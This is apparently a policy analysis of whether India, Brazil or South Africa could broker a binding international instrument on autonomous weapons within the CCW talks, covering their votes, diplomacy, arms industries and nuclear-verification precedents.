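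The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked before the conference for binding rules within a year, said that it "regrets" the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven sponsors, was milder, saying that "diplomats are very slow".

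The best argument for the Swiss and UN view is that the group's new mandate asks for more than the old one. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 they asked it for an instrument. The group now has a definition to start from and, on paper, has to finish the text. Defenders of this view can also say that Russia and the United States are still in the talks, which they would not be if the seven had walked out.

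Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Delay is a problem because a government that buys large numbers of autonomous drones by 2028 will have a stronger reason to insist that the definition exclude them. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and its officers will presumably have views on any text negotiated in Geneva.

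The critics may still make too much of the loss of the word "negotiate". The CCW's 2007 mandate on cluster munitions included it, and those talks ended without a protocol. A mandate to negotiate would have been harder for Russia and the United States to explain away, but either could still have rejected the treaty at the end.

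## Could India be a broker?

Whoever chairs the expert group in 2027 and 2028 will need a text that both the United States and Russia accept. An Indian diplomat produced one in 2018. India also works closely with both governments, hosted a large AI summit in February 2026 and chairs BRICS, a group of non-Western economies that includes Russia and China, in 2026. But India has resisted binding rules on military AI, and it buys and builds weapons that such rules would cover.

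### The principles of 2018

Amandeep Singh Gill, then India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the expert group when it first met in November 2017 and throughout 2018. Governments had held informal meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on any principles, but in August 2018 the group adopted ten by consensus. They include the principles that the laws of war apply to all weapons systems and that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2019, after Gill had left the chair, governments added an eleventh on how people and machines interact.

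Gill got past the dispute over definitions by asking at which points in a weapon's life people make decisions about it. The group's 2018 report lists political direction before development begins, research, testing, deployment and training, use, and assessment after use. Delegates who disagreed about whether an operator must supervise each attack could all accept that list. But it also allowed governments to describe decisions made long before an attack as human control, as India has since done.

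The principles created no legal duties, so states gave up little by agreeing to them. Two of them also suited India: that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and that the CCW is an appropriate place for the talks. Still, the United States, Russia and China all accepted a text that an Indian chairman had steered, which few diplomats have achieved. Gill became the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology in 2022, so he no longer speaks for India.

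### Friends in Washington, Moscow and BRICS

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi dealt with civilian subjects such as jobs, science and access to computing power. The United States and China both endorsed its closing declaration, weeks after both had declined to sign the Spanish summit's principles on military AI. India had the easier task, because its declaration contained nothing that would constrain an army. Still, the endorsements show that both governments will come to Delhi and agree to a common text.

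India's relations with Washington and Moscow are unusually good for a state that belongs to neither camp. India signed a ten-year defence framework with the United States in October 2025 and received President Putin in Delhi that December. Its air force relies on Russian S-400 missiles. These ties also leave India exposed to pressure. In August 2025 the United States doubled its tariff on Indian goods to 50 per cent to penalise India for buying Russian oil.

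These friendships may not help with autonomous weapons. A mediator between Washington and Moscow is useful when the two disagree, but both oppose a treaty. The disagreement in Geneva is between them and the majority of smaller states, whose trust India would also have to earn.

BRICS has a similar weakness. Its leaders' statement on AI governance, issued at their Rio summit in July 2025, covered development, data and access to technology but set no limits on weapons. The group works by consensus. Brazil co-sponsored the proposal for a binding protocol and Russia opposes one, so any common position on military AI would have to be vague. A BRICS text would also start at a disadvantage in Washington, where President Trump has threatened extra tariffs on countries that align with the group.

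India's clearest opportunity to act as a broker in 2026 was to preside over the CCW's review conference. The parties had decided that the president should come from the Non-Aligned Movement, to which India belongs. But the Movement "was not in the position to present a candidate", according to a United Nations transcript, even though India has a large disarmament staff. In June the Western group nominated Switzerland's Julien Thöni instead.

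### How India has voted

India's votes on military AI have softened since 2023, though its reservations have changed less.

| Resolution | India's vote | India's votes on single paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Against | Alone against two |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Abstained | Against two, abstained on two |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | In favour | Abstained on human rights law |
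| Military AI, 2025 | In favour | Abstained on two |
| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | Abstained | – |

In 2023 only Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia joined India in voting against Austria's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in the First Committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). India was the only state to vote against a paragraph affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to these weapons, and the only one to vote against a paragraph expressing concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict.

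The 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York, and India objected that "parallel mandates and processes" would duplicate the expert group's work. *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) also objects to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". India abstained on the resolution as a whole.

India voted for the resolution in 2025, having previously abstained, and its mission's explanation of vote thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. India was evidently not following Washington, which had turned against the resolution. But the vote hardly meant that India now supported a treaty. The resolution looked forward to negotiations, while India stressed that the group works by consensus and must not prejudge what kind of instrument it is writing.

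India also voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution on other military uses of AI in 2025, but abstained on two of its paragraphs. It stated that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts" in its mission's *India's Explanations of Vote (Post Voting) Other Disarmament Measures* (2025).

### India's three reasons

India says that the laws of war already govern armed conflict, whatever the technology, and so disputes that human rights law applies as well. The dispute matters because the laws of war generally allow soldiers to attack enemy fighters at any time, whereas human rights law normally allows lethal force only when it is necessary to protect life. Using a machine that hunts for people would be much harder to justify under human rights law. The International Court of Justice rejected India's general view in 1996, advising that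 the main treaty on civil and political rights continues to apply in wartime.

India also has a particular view of what existing law requires of a commander. In September 2025 its delegation commented on the Dutch chairman's phrase about context-appropriate human control and judgement, pointing out that the expert group had agreed on "human judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023 but had never joined the two. It asked which circumstances would count as "context", and said the phrase should not imply "continuous human involvement during system operation". Decisions taken "at design, programming, and mission-planning stages" could be enough, according to *Statement by India on Chair's Text* (2025).

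On this reading, an officer could choose a drone's search area and type of target before launch and have no further duty while it flew. Many of the limits in the rolling text also concern decisions that commanders make before launch, so this loophole may be smaller than it sounds. India and the states that want a treaty may be closer on substance than their arguments over the phrase suggest. They differ most over whether somebody must be able to stop the weapon after launch and whether any of these limits should be compulsory.

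The second reason is India's preference for the CCW, which it says is the right place because it balances "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". India is party to the convention and all five of its protocols, and it prefers a forum where the states that own the weapons take part. India can also block a result there, which it could not do at a conference that decides by vote. Its preference for consensus is not limited to weapons it wants to keep. In 2025 it called for a vote on part of a resolution about verifying nuclear disarmament because it thought the expert group concerned should work by consensus.

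India's third reason is that governments should not stigmatise a technology. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN told the expert group that emerging technologies help to reduce poverty, particularly in developing countries. South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* attributes this argument to India's position as both a military power and a developing economy, and says other governments have given it too little weight. India has some reason to worry, since rules against the spread of nuclear weapons kept it out of much of the civilian nuclear trade for decades after its 1974 test. The argument is weaker against the text under discussion in Geneva, which would restrict how armed forces use certain weapons and would not affect software for farms and hospitals.

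India is still open to treaties. It wants "substantive legal measures" to prevent an arms race in space, according to the mission's *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting) Outer Space Cluster* (2025). It also supports negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but rejects a moratorium on production in the meantime because such promises are voluntary, reversible and impossible to verify.

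The same complaint applies to the approach India favours for autonomous weapons. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, a research institute funded by the Indian defence ministry, describes India as championing "flexible, voluntary commitments". India could answer that compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons is hard to check, so a treaty might restrain India while giving it little more assurance about its rivals than a voluntary promise would.

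### China, Pakistan and the weapons India already has

India has fought wars with both of its nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan valley in 2020. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Indian officials said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night. India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, reportedly with Israeli Harop drones.

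The Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. India has also bought the older Israeli Harpy, which can wait for a radar to switch on and then dive at it without an operator choosing that radar. The Harpy would probably fall within the definition that the expert group accepted in September 2026. India therefore has a plain military motive for requesting a narrow definition.

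India is building more such weapons. The army has received Nagastra-1, a small loitering munition made by Solar Industries. Hindustan Aeronautics is developing the CATS Warrior, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside a piloted fighter, and government defence laboratories are developing an uncrewed stealth bomber called Ghatak. The army's Akashteer system combines data from many radars and helps assign targets to air-defence units. As far as the government has said, a person still commands these systems. But an army that expects hundreds of drones in a night will want the option of letting a machine fire without waiting for a person's approval.

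Pakistan has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. Its defence budget is smaller than India's, and it would gain from a treaty that stopped India from turning its larger technology industry into a military advantage. If India endorsed a ban, it would be accepting its rival's proposal with no assurance that China would abide by the ban.

India rejects even milder forms of regional restraint for a similar reason, since parity with Pakistan would leave it far weaker than China. On 2 November 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a text by Pakistan and Belarus on regional arms control by 180 votes to 2, with only Israel joining India in voting against it, as The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports. In 2024 India said that states' security concerns "extend beyond narrowly defined regions" and called preserving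 a regional balance "both unrealistic and unacceptable", according to the mission's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024).

### Holdout, mediator or expert?

India cannot lead a coalition to a treaty, because it does not want one and objects to talks outside the CCW. It has a somewhat better claim to be an expert. NDTV reports that India presented its framework for "trustworthy AI in defence" at a side event in Geneva and offered it as a contribution to international discussions. The framework covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, and tells Indian developers how to assess their own systems. It would persuade other governments more if India published results from using it, including the failures.

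On autonomous weapons, India has mostly been a holdout, though a mild one. It joined the consensus on the expert group's report in September 2026 and did not block the November mandate. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, was calling for such oversight three days after the conference closed. India was far more obstructive in 1996, when it vetoed the nuclear test ban in Geneva. But the test ban would have closed off an option India wanted, whereas nothing it accepted in 2026 limits its armed forces, so its restraint has not yet been seriously tested.

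The best argument for India as a mediator is that it has a military use for autonomous weapons, which also makes it reluctant to limit them. It faces drone attacks and has to defend long borders. Brazil would give up little by accepting limits, so American and Russian officers can dismiss its advice. If Indian generals said they could fight under a given restriction, their counterparts elsewhere would have reason to believe them. A draft written with Indian help would also be less likely to contain rules that no army could follow.

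This argument is strong, and Gill's chairmanship supports it, but it also depends on India being willing to accept a restriction that hurts it. South Africa had influence at the 1995 NPT conference after dismantling its bombs, whereas India refused to join the NPT so that it could keep the option of building nuclear weapons. A government's concessions are believable when it has weapons at stake, but they are also less likely. So far India has used its military experience mainly to argue for looser rules.

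India could still mediate on a smaller scale. Its view that control can come before launch might support a compromise in which armies accept firm limits on area, time and targets, and the majority of states stop asking for constant supervision. The United States and Russia might accept that more readily from India than from Austria. But India would have to accept the limits as obligations, or it would only be offering the majority of states a weaker version of what they already have.

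India has most to offer on nuclear command. The 2025 resolution demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, and India abstained. *India's Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting) Nuclear Weapons Cluster* (2025), from its mission, says that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve the systems around that decision. This position is narrower than the resolution, which also demands human control over those systems.

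It does give India a promise to build on, and it would matter most to Pakistan. The two governments have maintained limited nuclear agreements through far worse disputes. They still exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them, and since 2005 they have warned each other before testing ballistic missiles. A joint statement that only people will decide on nuclear use would not need a vote in Geneva or consent from Washington or Moscow. Neither side could check the other's computers, but each would have publicly stated what it expects of its own officers.

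## Could Brazil be a broker?

Unlike India, which could speak to the reluctant governments as one of them, Brazil belongs to the majority that wants binding rules. It joined Austria and Chile in proposing treaty negotiations in 2018. It chaired the expert group for two years, then organised much of the support for negotiating on the basis of the next chair's text, which was Dutch. But Brazil has also stayed out of a weapons ban that it disliked and refused nuclear inspections that most countries accept, and other governments may remember this when it asks them to accept limits.

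### Damico in the chair

Flávio Damico, a Brazilian diplomat, chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023. His first session opened less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia objected to the agenda, so delegates did much of their work informally, as they did again at the 2026 review conference. The group's 2022 report contained little of substance.

The report of May 2023 was better. It ruled out weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and said that states should, when necessary, limit a system's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operations. These two parts correspond roughly to the prohibitions and restrictions in the rolling text, so Robert in den Bosch had something to build on. Damico got Russia and the United States to accept them a year into the war in Ukraine. But they mostly restated existing law, as had the principles that India's Amandeep Gill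 steered through in 2018, and the limits on operations were only recommendations.

### How Brazil built a statement for 47 states

Brazil returned to the floor in 2024 as an ordinary delegation. In a consensus forum, a chairman can easily underestimate support that nobody voices, and small delegations often say nothing. A joint statement avoids this problem because one delegation reads a short text aloud and names every government that agrees with it.

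Brazil drafted its first statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, according to a working paper by Brazil (2025). Delegates then asked their capitals for permission to add their countries' names. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the CCW and three observers. Two months later the sponsors, now including Belgium, submitted the text to the CCW's annual meeting as a working paper, which put the list of names on the official record.

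The wording mattered more than the procedure. The paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) calls the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" but does not say that the instrument should be binding. Brazil's own paper for the same meeting asks for a legally binding one. By leaving "binding" out of the joint text, Brazil could recruit undecided governments. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members signed, as did Pakistan and Kazakhstan. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes joining as "a very low level of ask" and criticises Britain for not doing so. Stop Killer Robots noted that the signatories included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

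The sponsors had to collect the names again each time. Malawi and Samoa were on the first list but not the second, which added Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria. When the last session opened on 31 August 2026, Brazil read an updated statement drafted with Ireland and Norway. It had 41 names at that point, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and 47 by the end of the week. Colombia and Uruguay, which had signed in 2025, were not among the 41. They may have changed their policy, but it is equally likely that they did not answer an email.

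### From 42 states to 76

The table shows how support grew, using counts from Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions. The last column includes states that spoke for themselves or through another group.

| Date | States on Brazil's statement | All states ready to negotiate on the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | 42 |
| November 2025 | 44 | 46 |
| March 2026 | – | 72 |
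| September 2026 | 47 | 76 |

Brazil deserves only part of the credit for the growth in support. The largest increase came in March 2026, when 26 more states declared their support, many of them through a statement by the African parties. Algeria spoke for that group again in August and called the draft a sufficient foundation for negotiations, wording much like Brazil's. Without the African states, supporters would have been well short of the majority they reached among the CCW's parties.

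That majority made it hard to argue that the text was not ready for negotiation. It also gave Brazil and its six partners some grounds for proposing a binding protocol in October. But the 76 had backed a particular sentence that left out the main point in dispute, and some of them have never explicitly supported a binding treaty.

The weakness showed within days. The signatories had endorsed the draft as it stood before Russia and the United States cut it on the last day. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil said that the final report had "important shortcomings" but was a solid foundation for negotiations, preferably on a binding protocol. France, which had signed the statement, hoped for a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). In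 November both France and Germany suggested something short of a binding protocol. Their positions were consistent with Brazil's text, which had never asked for one.

A stricter statement would have exposed these differences while there was still time to work on them, but fewer governments would have signed it. Brazil probably made the right choice in 2025, since the immediate task was to show that the text had support. By the summer of 2026 the sponsors needed to ask the same governments a second, harder question, but they did not do so until the seven-state proposal in October, a month before the conference.

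### The cluster-munition treaty

Norway and Ireland, Brazil's co-drafters, had led the process that produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Brazil has never joined that treaty. It objected that Norway had taken the subject out of the CCW, where the major producers would have had to take part. It also complained that the exemption that covered Germany's artillery shell discriminated in favour of countries with advanced arms industries, and that Article 21, on joint operations, favoured allies of the United States.

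These are reasonable criticisms, and campaigners made the second one too. But Brazil also had a manufacturer to protect. Avibras made and exported cluster warheads for its Astros rocket launcher. Human rights researchers later found remnants of Brazilian cluster rockets in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition had fired them. Brazil could have criticised the exemptions and still given up its own weapons.

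The episode helps explain why Brazil has kept its campaign on autonomous weapons inside the CCW. It also suggests that Brazil would probably object to a treaty, and might stay out of it, if the treaty let advanced states keep their systems and closed the market to newcomers. A treaty could have that effect because many governments expect to exempt autonomous defences against missiles, and rich armies could more easily meet a rule that requires reliable control links or extensive testing.

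Brazil's attachment to the CCW may be weakening. In September 2026 it told the preparatory meeting that the final documents should have the broadest possible support, and that working methods should "enable, rather than prevent" the fulfilment of the convention's humanitarian purpose. This was a complaint about how some governments use consensus, but Brazil did not propose leaving the convention. It has also expressed concern about the landmine treaty, which it did join, telling the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025 that it saw "signs of erosion" there.

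### How Brazil and Argentina came to inspect each other

Brazil's most unusual qualification is the mutual inspection system it built with its rival Argentina. In the 1970s and 1980s the two countries each developed ways to enrich uranium, partly in secret. Neither belonged to the NPT or was yet bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and each worried that the other might build a bomb.

Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other in small steps, without a treaty or inspectors. Argentina told Brazil's president about its enrichment plant shortly before announcing it in 1983, and Brazil gave Argentina similar notice in 1987. That year President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina invited his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to visit the Argentine plant at Pilcaniyeu, and in 1988 Sarney received him at Brazil's plant at Aramar.

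In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. Each government tells the agency how much nuclear material it has at each site and reports any changes. Argentine inspectors check these declarations at Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors check them at Argentine sites, which gives the inspectors a strong reason to be thorough. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors also verify the material and draw their own conclusions. Brazil did not join the NPT until 1998, seven years after it accepted Argentine inspectors.

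Some of this would not transfer to military AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a bomb requires a known minimum amount, so missing material is a warning, but software has nothing comparable to measure.

Two rivals could follow the same order with military AI, beginning by inviting each other's officers to an exercise in which the hosts cut a drone's radio link and let the visitors watch what it does. The visitors would learn only how one drone behaved on one day. Sarney did not learn much about uranium from his tour either, but the tour was evidence that Argentina was willing to show him the plant.

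A dispute at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant offers a second lesson. In 2004 Brazil put panels around its centrifuges, saying their design was a commercial secret, and IAEA inspectors objected. Under a compromise, the inspectors could check the pipes and measure the uranium going in and out, while most of each machine stayed hidden. Under Altmann's scheme for recording drone attacks, outsiders would similarly check the record of an attack without reading the weapon's software.

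Brazil and Argentina had several advantages, however. They had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979, both had recently returned to civilian rule, and neither had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, which might gain most from copying them, have none of these advantages.

Brazil has also refused to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Argentina has not signed it either. Brazil argues that states without nuclear weapons should not have to accept new burdens while the nuclear powers fail to disarm, and its navy guards the enrichment technology it wants for a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2011 the group of countries that export nuclear technology accepted membership of ABACC as a substitute for the protocol in its rules on enrichment.

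The refusal would embarrass Brazil if it asked the United States or Russia to open their drone software to foreigners. But it may help Brazil design something less intrusive, because Brazilian officials know from experience which inspections a suspicious navy will tolerate. They have also shown some interest in the technical side. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Brazilian paper on using an engineering standard to help build confidence between states. The standard gives robot designers a common vocabulary for ethical behaviour.

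### The arms industry, Washington and the 2026 election

Brazil has a real arms industry but little stake in autonomous weapons so far. Embraer sells its C-390 military transport aircraft to several NATO members. The drone maker XMobots, in which Embraer bought a minority share in 2022, supplies the Brazilian army with a surveillance aircraft. Brazilian firms have also shown prototypes of loitering munitions, but the armed forces do not appear to depend on any weapon that would clearly fall under the expert group's definition. Brazil would therefore give up little today by accepting limits. Its willingness to accept them would be better tested if one of these companies won export orders for an autonomous munition before the talks end in 2028, since Brazil would then be in roughly the position it was in with Avibras in 2008.

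Relations with Washington have been rough. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods and linked it to the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup. Trump exempted aircraft, which was important for Embraer because American airlines buy many of its jets, and later lifted the extra duty on coffee and beef. Brazil read out its first joint statement on 5 September 2025, a month after the tariff took effect. The pressure was unrelated to weapons talks and did not make Brazil more cautious in Geneva.

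The winner of Brazil's October 2026 election takes office on 5 January 2027 and will instruct its diplomats while the expert group works on its new mandate. The result will probably affect Brazil's position in Geneva less than its access to Washington. Brazil asked for binding rules in 2018 under Michel Temer, submitted elements for a treaty with Chile and Mexico in 2021 under Bolsonaro, and organised the joint statements under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Damico kept the chair when Lula succeeded Bolsonaro in 2023. A president on good terms with Trump would get an easier hearing in Washington, but would have more to lose by sponsoring a text that the Americans oppose.

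Congress may be the larger obstacle. By late 2025, eight years after signing the nuclear ban treaty, Brazil had still not ratified it. If Brazil led a campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty and then took a decade to join, it would set a poor example.

### Leading the majority

Brazil is the strongest coalition leader among the candidates so far. In September 2026 *The Express Tribune* quoted Lex International as saying that Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading efforts to start negotiations. Automated Decision Research found that Brazil was among the five most active delegations at the March 2026 session. Its diplomats are also used to speaking for other countries. In the same fortnight as the last expert-group session, Brazil's ambassador in Vienna delivered the statement on monitoring nuclear tests for the G-77 and China (2026), a large group of developing countries.

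Brazil has not set a date and invited every government that agreed, as Canada and Norway did. In November it softened its position. Austria could host a conference, and Norway has done so before, but Brazil could bring in Latin American and perhaps African governments that might distrust a European project. If the three went ahead outside the CCW, Brazil would have to reverse the view it took on cluster munitions. Its participation would matter more than that of one more European state because it stayed out of the cluster-munition process.

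### Mediating between the great powers

Brazil's prospects as a mediator are poorer. Its best-known attempt in nuclear diplomacy came in May 2010, when Lula and the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for fuel for a research reactor. The United States had earlier wanted such a deal, and President Obama had mentioned that quantity in a letter to Lula a few weeks before. But Iran had by then produced much more uranium and intended to keep enriching it to a higher level, so the United States rejected the deal. In June the Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

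In 2024 Brazil and China published a joint six-point proposal for peace talks on Ukraine, which Ukraine rejected as too favourable to Russia. American officials who recall either episode are unlikely to think first of Brazil as a neutral go-between, and its membership of BRICS further weakens its case.

Governments still trust individual Brazilians to run meetings. Frederico Meyer, the ambassador who complained in November that diplomats are very slow, was chairing the working group on strengthening the biological weapons convention in December 2025. He told an Indian news agency that the "biggest gap" in governing those weapons was the "international situation", according to Lokmat Times' *Science evolves at the speed of light, diplomats move slowly* (2025). A chairman can tidy a text when the large powers want one, as Damico did in 2023, but he cannot make them want it.

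Brazil could chair the expert group again, but as chair it would have to stop campaigning for the protocol, and the majority would lose one of its best organisers. Peru's Elmer Schialer was free to write a compromise in October partly because Peru was not among the seven sponsors. Brazil is more useful in its current role. It mediates best within the majority, between governments that want a ban and those, such as France and Germany, that have agreed only to negotiate.

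## Could South Africa be a broker?

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, which neither India nor Brazil has done. Its diplomats have drawn on that record ever since. Like Brazil, South Africa wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but it has done much less to get one.

### Six bombs and a late confession

South Africa's white-minority government secretly built the bombs in the late 1970s and 1980s from uranium it had enriched itself. President F.W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme soon after taking office in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and by September its engineers had dismantled the bombs and melted down the uranium. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, after officials had shredded the weapon designs.

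The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to confirm that no nuclear material was missing. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs, so the inspectors studied the enrichment plant's operating records. They compared the uranium that had gone into the plant with what had come out, and checked the result against the stock in storage. The first figures did not balance, but after more work on the records the inspectors concluded that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have made.

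De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose once the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola. Many suspected he did not want a black-majority government to inherit the weapons. The African National Congress, which won the 1994 election, had not built the bombs and made no attempt to revive the programme. Its diplomats could therefore criticise the nuclear powers without sounding naive, and the nuclear powers had reason to trust them.

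That trust helped South Africa broker the 1995 extension of the NPT. The following year, African governments signed a treaty making their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone and named it after Pelindaba, South Africa's nuclear research centre. Jacob Selebi's chairmanship of the 1997 landmine negotiations in Oslo shows that South Africa's reputation extended beyond nuclear weapons.

South Africa has not always persuaded other governments, despite its nuclear record. In 2009 its candidate to lead the International Atomic Energy Agency, Abdul Minty, lost to Yukiya Amano of Japan, whom most Western governments preferred. South Africa also kept the uranium from its dismantled bombs, under international inspection, and turned down American requests to give up what remained.

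### Could a state earn the same standing on military AI?

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs in secret and asked other governments to believe it afterwards. The inspection, in which inspectors weighed uranium, gave those governments grounds to believe it. Inspectors could not weigh software in the same way, and a government could publicly wipe a targeting program from a server while keeping a copy elsewhere.

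A state could give up hardware instead. Destroying its autonomous Harpy drones would be a sacrifice for India and would show that it was willing to accept limits. But India could later load similar software into other drones, so this wouldn't prove that it had lost the ability to field autonomous weapons.

Combat experience may be the nearest substitute. Ukraine has used armed drones on a scale that few countries can match. It told the expert group in August 2026 that any wording must consider "the realities of armed conflict", according to a United Nations transcript. If Ukraine accepted firm limits after the war, other armies could hardly dismiss them as the work of people who had never fought. Ukraine's breach of the landmine treaty makes it an unlikely broker for now.

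South Africa has no autonomous weapons to give up, but some of its companies might want to build them. Milkor makes a large drone that can carry weapons, and Paramount has exhibited a small attack drone designed to fly in swarms. State-owned Denel, which has struggled for years to pay its staff, makes missiles and surveillance drones. If South Africa accepted limits today, it would give up possible exports rather than weapons its army depends on. Brazil is in roughly the same position. Giving up possible exports carries much less authority than South Africa's dismantling of its six nuclear bombs.

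### What South Africa has said in Geneva and New York

In October 2025 South Africa (2025) told the General Assembly's First Committee that the Dutch chairman's draft was "a good basis" for work towards negotiating a binding treaty, though it did not want to rush. It also said that human rights law should apply to autonomous weapons alongside the laws of war, a position India disputes.

On 31 August 2026, when the group's last session opened, South Africa proposed adding one word to the definition so that a system would have to be able to "positively identify" its target, as well as select and engage it. The South African delegate argued that this would make identification more certain and help settle who was accountable for mistakes.

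The proposal could have had the opposite effect. A drone that often mistakes tractors for tanks cannot positively identify anything, so its owner could argue that the rules did not apply to it. Reliability makes more sense as a condition for using a weapon, which is how the draft already treated it.

South Africa was also reopening a paragraph that others wanted to leave alone. Algeria, speaking for the African parties, had just asked that any further changes not weaken the text. France spoke immediately after South Africa and supported the chairman's definition, and Nigeria later backed the whole draft as it stood.

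South Africa has never voted against Austria's yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, but it has left the campaigning to others. The African co-sponsors of the 2026 resolution were Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). South Africa was not among the 41 governments Brazil named when it read its joint statement on 31 August, nor among the seven that proposed a protocol in October.

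A South African parliamentary delegation went further in October 2026 and called for a binding instrument on all military use of AI, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *South African (SA) Delegation Calls for Binding International Rules*. That would include targeting support as well as autonomous weapons. However, the delegation was speaking at a meeting of parliamentarians in Tanzania, and it does not instruct South Africa's diplomats in Geneva.

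### A small team with many conferences

South Africa told the August session that it had followed the chairman's informal consultations closely but "could not intervene" in them, and gave no reason. It may have meant only the latest rounds, since its delegate also mentioned concerns that South Africa had raised informally.

A shortage of staff is a plausible explanation. The last round of consultations took place on 25 August, the same week South Africa was presiding over the annual conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In its speech there, South Africa mentioned that it had just won a seat on the African Union's Peace and Security Council and was chairing the Southern African Development Community. In November it presided over the nuclear ban treaty's review conference. It also leads the yearly UN resolution on small arms with Colombia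 and Japan.

South Africa's diplomats have sensibly put small arms ahead of autonomous weapons, because small arms kill far more Africans. But a delegation needs to attend almost every session to influence a consensus text. Automated Decision Research does not name South Africa or any other African state among the delegations that spoke at least five times in March 2026.

### Who led the African Group?

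The African parties to the CCW, whose support had created the majority for negotiations, favoured a binding instrument in their March 2026 statement. In August they called the draft a "sufficient foundation for negotiations on an instrument", leaving out "binding". They also asked that the rules not stop states from lawfully developing, buying and using the technology they need for defence. That request would suit South African manufacturers, but equally governments that import drones.

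Algeria read the August statement, and South Africa said it agreed. This does not prove that Algeria wrote it, because the African Group's spokesman changes with the forum and sometimes with the month. Nigeria spoke for the Group at the CCW's 2021 review conference, where South Africa also made its own speech (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*). In New York, Guinea-Bissau's ambassador spoke as the Group's chair for October 2025 (Sane, 2025, *Statement on Behalf of the African Group*). Sierra Leone spoke for the Group at the arms trade conference (African Group, 2026).

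Group statements do not name their drafters, so outsiders cannot be sure who wrote this one. South Africa may have contributed wording, but there is no sign that it led. The Group's demand for a binding treaty predates 2026. The *Freetown Communique* (2024) of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) recalls that the Group had asked for one in 2021.

### AI at the G20 and BRICS

South Africa had more freedom to set the agenda as president of the G20 in 2025. It devoted one of its three task forces to AI, data governance and innovation. The leaders' declaration, adopted in Johannesburg that November, promoted AI for African development but set no limits on its military use. Such limits were unlikely because the G20 mainly deals with economics.

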